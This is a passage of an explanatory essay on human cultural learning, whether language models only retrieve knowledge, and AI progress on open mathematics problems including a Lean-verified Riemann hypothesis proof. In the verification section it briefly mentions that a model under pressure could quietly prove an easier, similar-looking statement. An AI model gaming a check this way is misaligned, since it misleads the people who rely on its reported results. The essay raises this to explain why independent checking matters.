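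Equal scores on the physical tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave Herrmann's tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Either apes are no cleverer than monkeys, or the tests miss differences between them. It is well established that children copy more readily than apes, but researchers still dispute how much of this tendency is innate.

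### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, studied how faithfully children copy. They showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first tapped and removed a bolt on top and poked a stick into the hole beneath it. This did nothing, because a barrier inside blocked the stick. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and pulled out the reward with the stick. One version of the box was opaque and the other was transparent, so the barrier was visible.

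Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box put the stick into the useless top hole in 59% of their insertions. This fell to 6% when they moved on to the transparent box. Children who started with the opaque box used the top hole 71% of the time, and 80% of the time with the transparent box, where they could see that it was useless. They did this even though the experimenter had left the room and told them to get the reward however they liked.

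Adults also copy needless steps. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) set up a puzzle box at Edinburgh Zoo, where someone posing as a visitor opened it with some needless steps. Most of the people who watched, including adults, copied all of them without knowing they were in an experiment. Apes behave differently in such tests. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that questions several claims of human uniqueness, this difference is the most convincing of them.

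Horner and Whiten suggest that children pay more attention to what the demonstrator does and intends, and may assume the needless steps are deliberate. Copying those steps only wastes time in the experiment, but elsewhere a learner often can't tell which steps matter, and leaving one out can be fatal.

### The explorers and the fern

In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior of Australia. On the way back, they and their companion John King ran out of food and got stuck at Cooper's Creek. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* says the Yandruwandha, who lived there and seemed to thrive, gave them cakes made from nardoo, a clover-like fern. Burke disliked depending on people he considered inferior, and State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* describes him rudely refusing gifts of food.

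When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men gathered and ate nardoo by themselves. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1. Wills wrote in his diary that starving on nardoo was "by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness. He and Burke died in 1861, probably of beriberi, a vitamin B1 deficiency. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Henrich retells the story in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* and describes how the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo. They ground it and rinsed it with a lot of water, cooked the meal in contact with ash, and ate the gruel using mussel shells. He suggests that each step limited the enzyme's effect. None of them knew about enzymes or vitamins, and a hungry newcomer could easily have thought the ash and the shells served no purpose.

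The explorers' deaths are weaker evidence than the story suggests. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* explains that the traditional preparation only partly neutralises the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha also ate many other foods. Three exhausted men who ate almost nothing but nardoo might have died even if they had prepared it correctly. Burke had also turned away people who could have helped, whereas other European expeditions recruited Aboriginal men as guides, trackers and finders of food and water, according to *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills* (2013).

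Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) give a similar example from the Arctic in *The cultural niche*. Sir John Franklin's expedition got trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846, with a large library and food for three years. All the men eventually died, although the Netsilik had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and he came home safely.

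Their best evidence comes from people who already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but could not make them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 with these tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again. They had the same minds and surroundings as their grandparents, and the survivors had even seen the tools, but two generations could not reinvent them.

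### Techniques that nobody fully understands

Copying doesn't automatically make a group better off. Boyd and colleagues explain why with a model from evolutionary theory. Suppose that knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 points and the effort of working it out takes away 3, leaving 7. The first person to copy it gets all 10, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and the more people copy other copiers, the more often their method is out of date. Copying stops spreading once copiers are right only 70% of the time, because they then also average 7, and the whole group is exactly as well off as before anybody copied.

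Copying therefore has to help the group find or keep better methods. People can work things out for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy only when it isn't. They can make small improvements to what they copied, which is much easier than starting from nothing, and pass on the improved version. They can also copy whoever is most successful. A young hunter might notice that his uncle's bow shoots further than his and that it is thicker, less tapered and strung with a different plait of sinew. If he copies all three features, he gets a better bow even if only the plait matters. After many generations of such copying, a group may have an excellent bow that none of its members could explain.

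This process is *cumulative culture*. Fijian women, for example, have taboos against eating certain sea creatures while pregnant or nursing, which protect them from species that are often poisonous. The women agree about what not to eat but give quite different reasons. The same readiness to copy also preserves customs that do no good, as long as the harm isn't obvious.

Pre-training a language model is a little like the children's behaviour at the puzzle box. It rewards the model for reproducing human text, including its needless steps and mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever gets the right result, which is closer to what the chimpanzees did with the transparent box.

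### Somebody had to think of it first

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others give individual reasoning a much larger role. They say that people live in a "cognitive niche", in which they reason about cause and effect rather than relying on specialised instincts as other animals do. People use mental models of how things work to invent traps, tools and medicines suited to where they live, then test and improve these inventions within their own lifetimes. On this view, learning from others mostly saves people from having to make the same discoveries again.

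Boyd and colleagues quote this view to dispute it, but one of their examples gives it some support. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters could not use them from kayaks, which veered off course as soon as a hunter stopped paddling to aim. In 1824 a respected hunter called Jens Reimer began looking for a solution. He tried trailing a line behind the kayak, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern to imitate the rudders on European ships. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their versions below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Others improved the design over the next 50 years.

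Reimer understood the problem and reasoned his way to two attempted solutions. An accident then produced the design that worked, and copying preserved it. The Polar Inuit's losses show that individual reasoning could not replace generations of accumulated knowledge, at least in a small group struggling to survive. But accumulating that knowledge may still require some reasoning, since even Boyd's simplest copier has to judge whose bow is better.

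### Are language models more like libraries?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, apply the theory of cultural learning to AI. They argue that people are wrong to see large models as intelligent agents in the making. Writing, print and libraries let people use what others have found out. Markets and bureaucracies condense large amounts of information into something simple, such as a price, from which a buyer can judge how scarce wheat is without knowing about last year's harvests. A large model does both, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

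Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their models of it as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that large models do none of this, and that more data and computing power won't change that. They accept that some future artificial system might do these things. Cultural technologies also depend on people who discover things, because "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of Farrell's co-authors, wrote more bluntly on his website that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

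This describes pre-training well and explains some of the models' weaknesses. A summary of human writing should be least reliable on subjects people have written little about, and GPT-4's difficulty choosing a teapot as a tool for drawing a circle fits that.

The best reply is that developers now also train models on the results of the models' own attempts, and some models do much of what Farrell and colleagues say only agents can do. For example, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games by playing them. The games were unpublished, so it had no stored answers to retrieve. AlphaZero, which is not a language model, discovered chess ideas that were new to world champions, who then learned them from it. Neither system chose its own goal, so part of the contrast with people remains, but a system can find better answers than people do without choosing its own goals.

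Calling something a technology also doesn't limit how well it performs. A market is a social technology by Farrell and colleagues' own definition, and it can set prices that no official could calculate. If a large model combines knowledge from thousands of fields, more than any individual could master, it may reach better answers than any individual, whether or not it is an agent. They even suggest that such models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

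### Ten bits per second

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks machines have an advantage in sharing knowledge. Many copies of a network can start with the same weights and train on different data. Each copy computes how its weights should change, and all of them apply the average of these changes, so every copy learns from data it never processed. In a 2023 interview, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to put what they know into words or actions that others must interpret.

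This is a slow way to share knowledge. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for speaking, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second.

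GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits. A data centre can copy that much in minutes, while a person communicating at 10 bits per second would need almost 9,000 years without a break to pass it on.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the number of bits stored in weights doesn't measure useful knowledge. "Soak the nardoo before you eat it" has 33 characters, so at about one bit per character it carries about 33 bits. It takes three seconds to type, yet Burke and Wills badly needed to know it. A short message can be very useful to a listener who already knows what soaking and eating are. N. Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little, which would mean that a slow channel also has benefits.

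A more practical limit is that this kind of sharing happens mainly during training. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that everyday use does not change AI systems the way work changes a human practitioner, although some systems keep files of notes and a few research systems do learn from their own use. A million copies of a model may deal with a million customers in a day without any copy improving. Developers can train the next version on records of that work, but the improvement comes later and depends on which records the company decides to keep.

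### Do AI agents form a culture?

AI agents that learned from one another while they worked would have something closer to human social learning. Researchers have often tried this by having several agents debate a question. Richardson and colleagues review the results and find that debate does not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking its most common answer, given the same amount of computing.

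If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. Debate could improve on this only if it moved the agents towards the truth, but in standard debates between similar agents, each round leaves their beliefs unchanged on average. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so voting usually helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

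Honeybees choose nest sites better because each scout has visited a different place. The scouts advertise what they found and send stop signals to bees advertising rival sites, until one site has enough support. People in a group also bring different knowledge. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger mention diverse perspectives as one condition for a group to outperform its best member, and Farrell and colleagues suggest building societies of models with different outlooks. So debates between near-identical agents are poor evidence of what a more varied group could do.

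LLM agents can develop shared customs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired up agents and had each pick a name from a list. Agents gained points when they matched their partner and could remember only their own recent rounds. The whole group settled on one name without any central control. Groups also developed a preference for certain names even when single agents had none. These conventions are a form of culture, as greetings are, but the winning name is no better than the others, so the group isn't accumulating improvements.

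Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, comes closer to cumulative culture. Language models suggest changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Hunters do much the same when they copy the best bow in the village and alter it slightly. The method works because the test reliably identifies the better program. Without such a test, models that learn from other models are like Boyd's copiers. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger warn that training AI on AI-generated text creates a feedback loop that amplifies errors. Their warning applies to copying, by AI or people, that nobody checks against the world.

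### One person or everyone

If X is social learning, step 2 of the general argument is only partly true. Language models learn a lot from other people, but almost entirely from what those people have recorded. A model trained in 1860 on every page ever printed would have had no more information about nardoo than Burke had, because the Yandruwandha had not written their method down. Like a traveller, it would have had to ask them or watch them cook. A toddler can learn from a demonstration at once, while most AI systems still depend on somebody having described or filmed it.

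Whether cultural learning helps humans stay ahead of AI depends on which humans the AI is compared with. An individual owes most of their ability to other people, but a language model learns from the same accumulated knowledge and has processed far more of the written part than anyone could read. In well-documented subjects, cultural learning therefore gives an individual no clear advantage over the model. Individuals even look easier to outthink under this theory, according to which none of them is very capable alone.

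Humanity as a whole is a far stronger opponent, and Rodriguez Louro and Rodger insist on this comparison in their February 2026 essay. But if humanity may also use AI, the claim that AI will not surpass us is true by definition, whatever machines can do. The claim could be false only if the human side's tools are limited, for example by the 2010 cut-off that Genewein and colleagues use. A fair contest of that kind would be hard to organise, but testing AI on an old unsolved problem comes close, because generations of experts have already worked on it and built on one another's attempts.

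## Open problems in mathematics: from finding old papers to the Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics are the cleanest available test of whether AI can do more than retrieve. They have no known answers to look up, and working on them takes no laboratory and very little bodily experience. Mathematicians also have clear standards for what counts as a proof. Until late 2025, most of the published evidence seemed to count against AI.

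### Small kiwis and tall towers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple altered familiar school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. When the researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, some models subtracted five. Such irrelevant clauses lowered models' scores by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

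The models were certainly matching patterns here, since every number matters in most school problems. But children do the same. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 calculated an age from the numbers. They could reason, but they had learned to expect school problems to have answers. The Apple study had no human comparison group, and the strongest model it tested lost far less accuracy than the weakest.

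A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, gave reasoning models longer and longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take seven moves and ten take 1,023. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

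Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. The output limit cannot explain every failure, because some models went wrong on towers well within it. A low error rate on each move explains more of the failures, since a solver that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake in fewer than 1% of attempts. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, by having language models vote on each small step. The models' unreliability over long sequences is a serious weakness in mathematics, where one false step ruins a proof, but checking each step can remove much of it.

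### Ten problems that already had answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted online that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers, and Weil deleted his post.

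Finding the papers was useful, because specialists had overlooked some of them for decades. But it was retrieval, and it gave ten good examples to people who suspected that AI's discoveries were really other people's.

### A random walk through divisors

Erdős problem 1196, which dates from the 1960s, is about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member *a* contributes 1/(*a* log *a*) to a total. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether this total can be noticeably more than 1 if all the members are very large. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had shown that it cannot be much more than 1.4. In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, and the model found a proof that the limit is 1.

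The central idea is simple enough to explain:

1. Start with a huge number and keep dividing it by randomly chosen factors. From 60, for example, the path might go to 30, 6, 2 and 1.
2. Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can contain at most one member of the set.
3. The chances of landing on each of the members therefore add up to at most 1.
4. A standard formula from number theory gives probabilities for choosing the factors. With these, the chance of landing on a large *a* is about 1/(*a* log *a*), so the total in the problem cannot be much more than 1 either.

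This time, no paper contained the answer. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that everybody who had worked on the problem before had begun with the same standard moves. The model used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had applied to this question. Lichtman described the model's write-up as poor, and experts had to work out what the idea was.

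Larger results followed, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, and in September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. That problem and the Riemann hypothesis were among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000.

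### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Nobody has a simple rule for predicting the next one, but mathematicians can estimate how many there are up to a given number. In *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, Datta (2026) gives the example of Carl Friedrich Gauss's method, which predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, 129 more than the actual 78,498.

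In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found a formula for this error. It uses the zeros of the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The zeros are the points where the result is zero. Each of the relevant zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the zero's real part, one of its two coordinates, determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.9 would add a wave that grows like *n*^0.9. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one line, called the "critical line". If this is true, the error grows hardly faster than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 for a million and a million for a trillion.

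Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mentions hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", so a proof also confirmed the conclusions of all those results.

### A failed attempt that found something else

In the summer of 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it did prove that a larger share of the zeros lies on the critical line than anyone had shown before. The resulting paper (Claude, 2026) credits the argument to the model, while Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. According to TechSpot, the human input was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going". TechSpot also quotes James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, who thought the result seemed to supply the "new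 real idea" the problem needed.

The records of this attempt are the best evidence of how such a system works. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one copy of Claude, which worked for about three and a half hours without using the internet. Another copy had told it to develop a particular idea. When that failed, the first copy turned the same mathematical object around and used it in a way its instructions had not suggested. Anthropic also lists many other approaches that failed, with notes such as "no-go" and "no mechanism". The transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, so it doesn't show how the model found the idea that worked. But the records do show a search, in which Claude proposed approaches, tested them and abandoned most of them.

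The 377 results OpenAI announced on 6 October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error to some power of *n* lower than 1, though not as low as 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof revealed hidden connections between old concepts. Mathematicians had expected it to need new ones. The proof relied partly on techniques pioneered by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

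### Alpöge, Claude and Stepanov's trick

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a family of similar functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note in which Alpöge describes who did what.

Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. It proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof has to show that a certain equation does not have too many solutions. Stepanov does this by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there can be at most 100 solutions.

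Mathematicians check whether a zero of a polynomial is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, which means calculating how fast it changes. There is no obvious way to differentiate the number 7, so this method does not carry over to ordinary primes. Alpöge had been combining two different ideas that worked in a toy problem, and he says he guided the work to the right situation for using them on the real one. The plan was to link many "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link would serve the same purpose as one repeated zero.

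According to Alpöge, Claude suggested a chain of about √X links for a sum over primes up to X. A longer chain gains more but also loses more, and the loss grows with the square of the length, so an intermediate length is best. As a simplified example, suppose a chain of *m* links limited the error to X/*m* + *m*, with X at one million. Ten links would give a limit of about 100,000, and so would 100,000 links. A thousand links, the square root of a million, would give 2,000, which is close to the square-root error that Riemann's hypothesis requires.

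Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with one of the results OpenAI had released, so by then AI systems and people were building on other AI systems' results.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

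A day later, volunteers had checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four things they established:

1. The statement was right. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann hypothesis in a form that experts had examined.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same file.
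3. The code proved that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof was valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

The third point matters because a model under pressure to succeed could prove an easier statement that looks similar. The fourth addresses the worry that one program was just approving another's work. The proof is correct, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in versions written in other languages.

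On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version, with 76,000 lines. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all of its code, while people provided direction and suggestions. Deleting unused parts had shortened the original by only about 8%. The new version needed some different arguments, so Claude had to do more than tidy the code.

### Old ingredients in a new order

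Someone who thinks AI only recombines existing ideas can still argue that people supplied every ingredient of these proofs. For quasi-Riemann, this seems largely true. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but not put together. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof used completely different ingredients. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique.

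But combining known techniques into a new proof is search rather than retrieval, because it requires generating steps, checking them and revising the plan. This is true even if people have already used every step for something else. If a proof uses ten techniques from a stock of 1,000, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, almost all of them useless, and when nobody has proved the result before, there is no stored proof to look up. Similarity to earlier proofs can suggest a promising first step, as a chess master's recognition suggests a move, but the step may fail, and someone then has to work out why and try another. Each success also changes the problem, because a new intermediate result makes further steps possible.

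Human mathematicians work in much the same way. In March 2026, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them needs either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By that standard, finding a hidden connection is one of the achievements people were hoping for.

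The first half is harder to assess. A calculator could not subtract three from two until somebody came up with the concept of negative numbers. Mathematicians call inventing such concepts theory building, and they value it at least as highly as proving theorems. Whether AI has done this is still an open question, close to what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap". It is also difficult to trace where AI's mathematical ideas come from, as Scientific American noted after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

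### The jockey and the horse

Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Alpöge had dreamed of proving the hypothesis since he was a student and had studied the tools he might need. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has not published his prompts or his computing budget, and his own short account is the main evidence of who contributed what. By that account, he supplied the direction, and a less expert user might have made no progress with the same model.

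So the proof is not an example of AI outthinking mathematicians on its own, but it is much stronger evidence that the model did more than retrieve. Alpöge would not have needed Claude if he had known how to finish the proof, and he couldn't have led it step by step through mathematics he says he had not yet mastered. Other results from the same year needed less steering. Price was an amateur, and the copy of Claude that found the August result took its instructions from another copy.

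Choosing a research direction is also a kind of thinking that machines may learn. Alpöge needed years of preparation to choose which toy problem to study and to notice that it resembled the real one. Nobody has shown that a model could have made those choices for this problem, but in August a model successfully switched approaches when its assigned one failed.

A rival attempt gives some idea of what people can do without AI. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages after almost 12 years of work. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised his doctorate, considered it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If he completes it, he will have matched the result alone and by a different route. Alpöge and Claude, however, took about six weeks from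 the first entry in their timeline to solve a problem that no one else had solved in 167 years.

### A proof that nobody understood

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede call the result an empty triumph. They think a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can grasp why a theorem is true without trusting anyone. Code that only a machine can read through does not provide this. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, similarly said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was. Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Tao appreciated the progress but compared it to strip-mining. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

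These critics are right that the goal of mathematics is human understanding. A correct answer is therefore only part of the work, and AI had not done the rest by 20 November. But their objection is about how well people understood the proof in its first days, and it does not show that the proof contains nothing to understand.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon broke the argument down into 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a positive whole number that can be halved ten times without a remainder must be at least 1,024. If a separate argument proves that it is below 1,000, some assumption must be false. The proof constructs far more complicated objects whose high divisibility conflicts with their limited size in a similar way, which restricts how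 far the number of primes can differ from the expected number. Rubinstein's longer account, prepared with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, though Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that several intermediate results still lacked a readable proof.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to more functions. Its version assumes three results from the literature, and checkers still had to confirm that it stated them correctly. If the extension is correct, the proof contains a method that others can use, as well as an answer.

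Whether Claude understood the proof depends on what understanding means. A proof can't show whether the model had a feeling of insight. But if understanding means being able to use ideas in new circumstances, find a shorter route and repair a step that fails, Claude did much of what people normally take as evidence of it. It was much worse at explaining. Quanta Magazine reports that Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called another paper from August, which Alpöge had written using Claude, "so poorly written". A mathematician who proves great theorems but can't explain them would still outthink others at proving theorems, though not at teaching or at building theories that others can use.

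### Where no program can check the answer

Besides reassuring readers, Lean helps find correct proof steps among many failed attempts. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a step right on each try, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct one, which Lean will identify. Without a checker, someone who picks an attempt at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing a correct one. Models also get their most useful practice on problems where a program can check the answers.

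Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, therefore expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including research on making AI better (quoted by Mowshowitz). *Understanding AI* instead raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Both could be right, because tasks differ in how fully the results can be checked. Programmers can test software within seconds, although the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A program can check that a wedding plan stays within budget and gives no guest two seats. But the couple won't know whether the guests will enjoy themselves until the day, and they can't hold the wedding many times and choose the best version. Scientists can test their ideas, but often slowly. In politics or law, experts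 may never agree on what the right answer was.

In mathematics, Claude excelled at proofs, which Lean can check, and did badly at clear writing, which no such program can check. Forecasting is another weakness. Mowshowitz describes a Claude model that put the chance of such a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. One surprising event doesn't prove a forecast unreasonable, and human forecasters had expected the proof in about 2035, but there was no checker to correct the model's confidence.

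Success at proofs is therefore good evidence about how well AI will do in programming and other fields with quick, reliable tests, and much weaker evidence about fields without them. That doesn't mean people will stay ahead in those fields, because people also learn slowly when nobody can tell them whether they were right, and experts there are often wrong and overconfident. A machine would only have to be less wrong than the experts, though this would be hard to confirm without a reliable test.

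## A proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data, and the reply

Engineers could test Dreyfus's argument from the body by building things, but a mathematical proof could go further and show that some ability is out of reach for every machine. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a narrower proof that training a system on human behaviour cannot produce human-like thinking in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a computer could therefore think like a person in principle. They dispute the claim, common among AI companies, that such a machine is inevitable and will arrive soon.

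### An engineer with every advantage

The proof begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and works under far better conditions than any real company. Ingenia has as many error-free, unbiased examples of human behaviour as anyone could want, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Ingenia also knows that a suitable program exists. If the task is too hard even under these conditions, it must be too hard in reality.

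Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning and define it as follows:

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits (ones and zeros), and a behaviour is another such string. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B(s)* contains those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- Ingenia receives examples of situations paired with behaviours. They come from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each pair occurs.
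- Ingenia also has a limited amount of computer memory, *K* bits, and must find a program *A* that fits into it.
- The program succeeds if, for situations drawn from *D*, the probability that *A(s)* is in *B(s)* is at least |*B(s)*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

A program that picks behaviours at random scores |*B(s)*|/|*B*|. If two out of eight possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, that score is 25%. Ingenia's program has to beat it by a margin ε, which may be tiny and may shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than 1 over a fixed power of *n*. With ε = 1/*n*² and situations of 100 bits, a score of 25.01% would be enough. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, since a similarly small chance of finding one counts as a solution.

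### Why the search gets out of hand

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. They call it intractable if no method does. A running time of 2ⁿ steps eventually outgrows any fixed power. For an input of 10 bits, *n*³ and 2ⁿ are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024 steps, but for 100 bits, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. When a problem is intractable, faster computers therefore only help with slightly longer inputs.

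Suppose Ingenia wants to predict whether a neighbour will go for a walk from three yes-or-no facts: whether it is raining, whether it is the weekend and whether the neighbour's dog is awake. These facts can combine into 2³ = 8 situations. A rule for the neighbour's behaviour gives a yes or no for each situation, so even three facts allow 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

| Facts in a situation | Situations | Possible yes-or-no rules |
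|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 20 | about 1 million | a number with more than 315,000 digits |

If Ingenia has watched the neighbour in five of the eight situations, eight rules still fit. For each unseen situation, half of these rules predict a walk and half don't. With ten facts, about 17 million rules would still fit after Ingenia had seen 1,000 of the 1,024 situations.

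Describing a real situation takes far more than ten bits. In a press release that ScienceBlog republished, van Rooij points out that a conversation may depend on something said fifteen minutes ago, or a year ago. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, fifteen minutes of talk comes to 9,000 bits.

Most rules are too complicated for a program that fits into Ingenia's memory, so the number of rules is only part of the difficulty. Suppose the limit is 1,000 bits and some program of that size predicts the neighbour perfectly. About 7,000 random examples would almost certainly rule out every program of that size that is wrong more than a tenth of the time. Ingenia would therefore need only a modest amount of data, but would have more than 10³⁰¹ programs to test. A fast method for finding a good program without testing them all would solve the problem, but the proof is meant to show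 that no such method exists.

### The proof in outline

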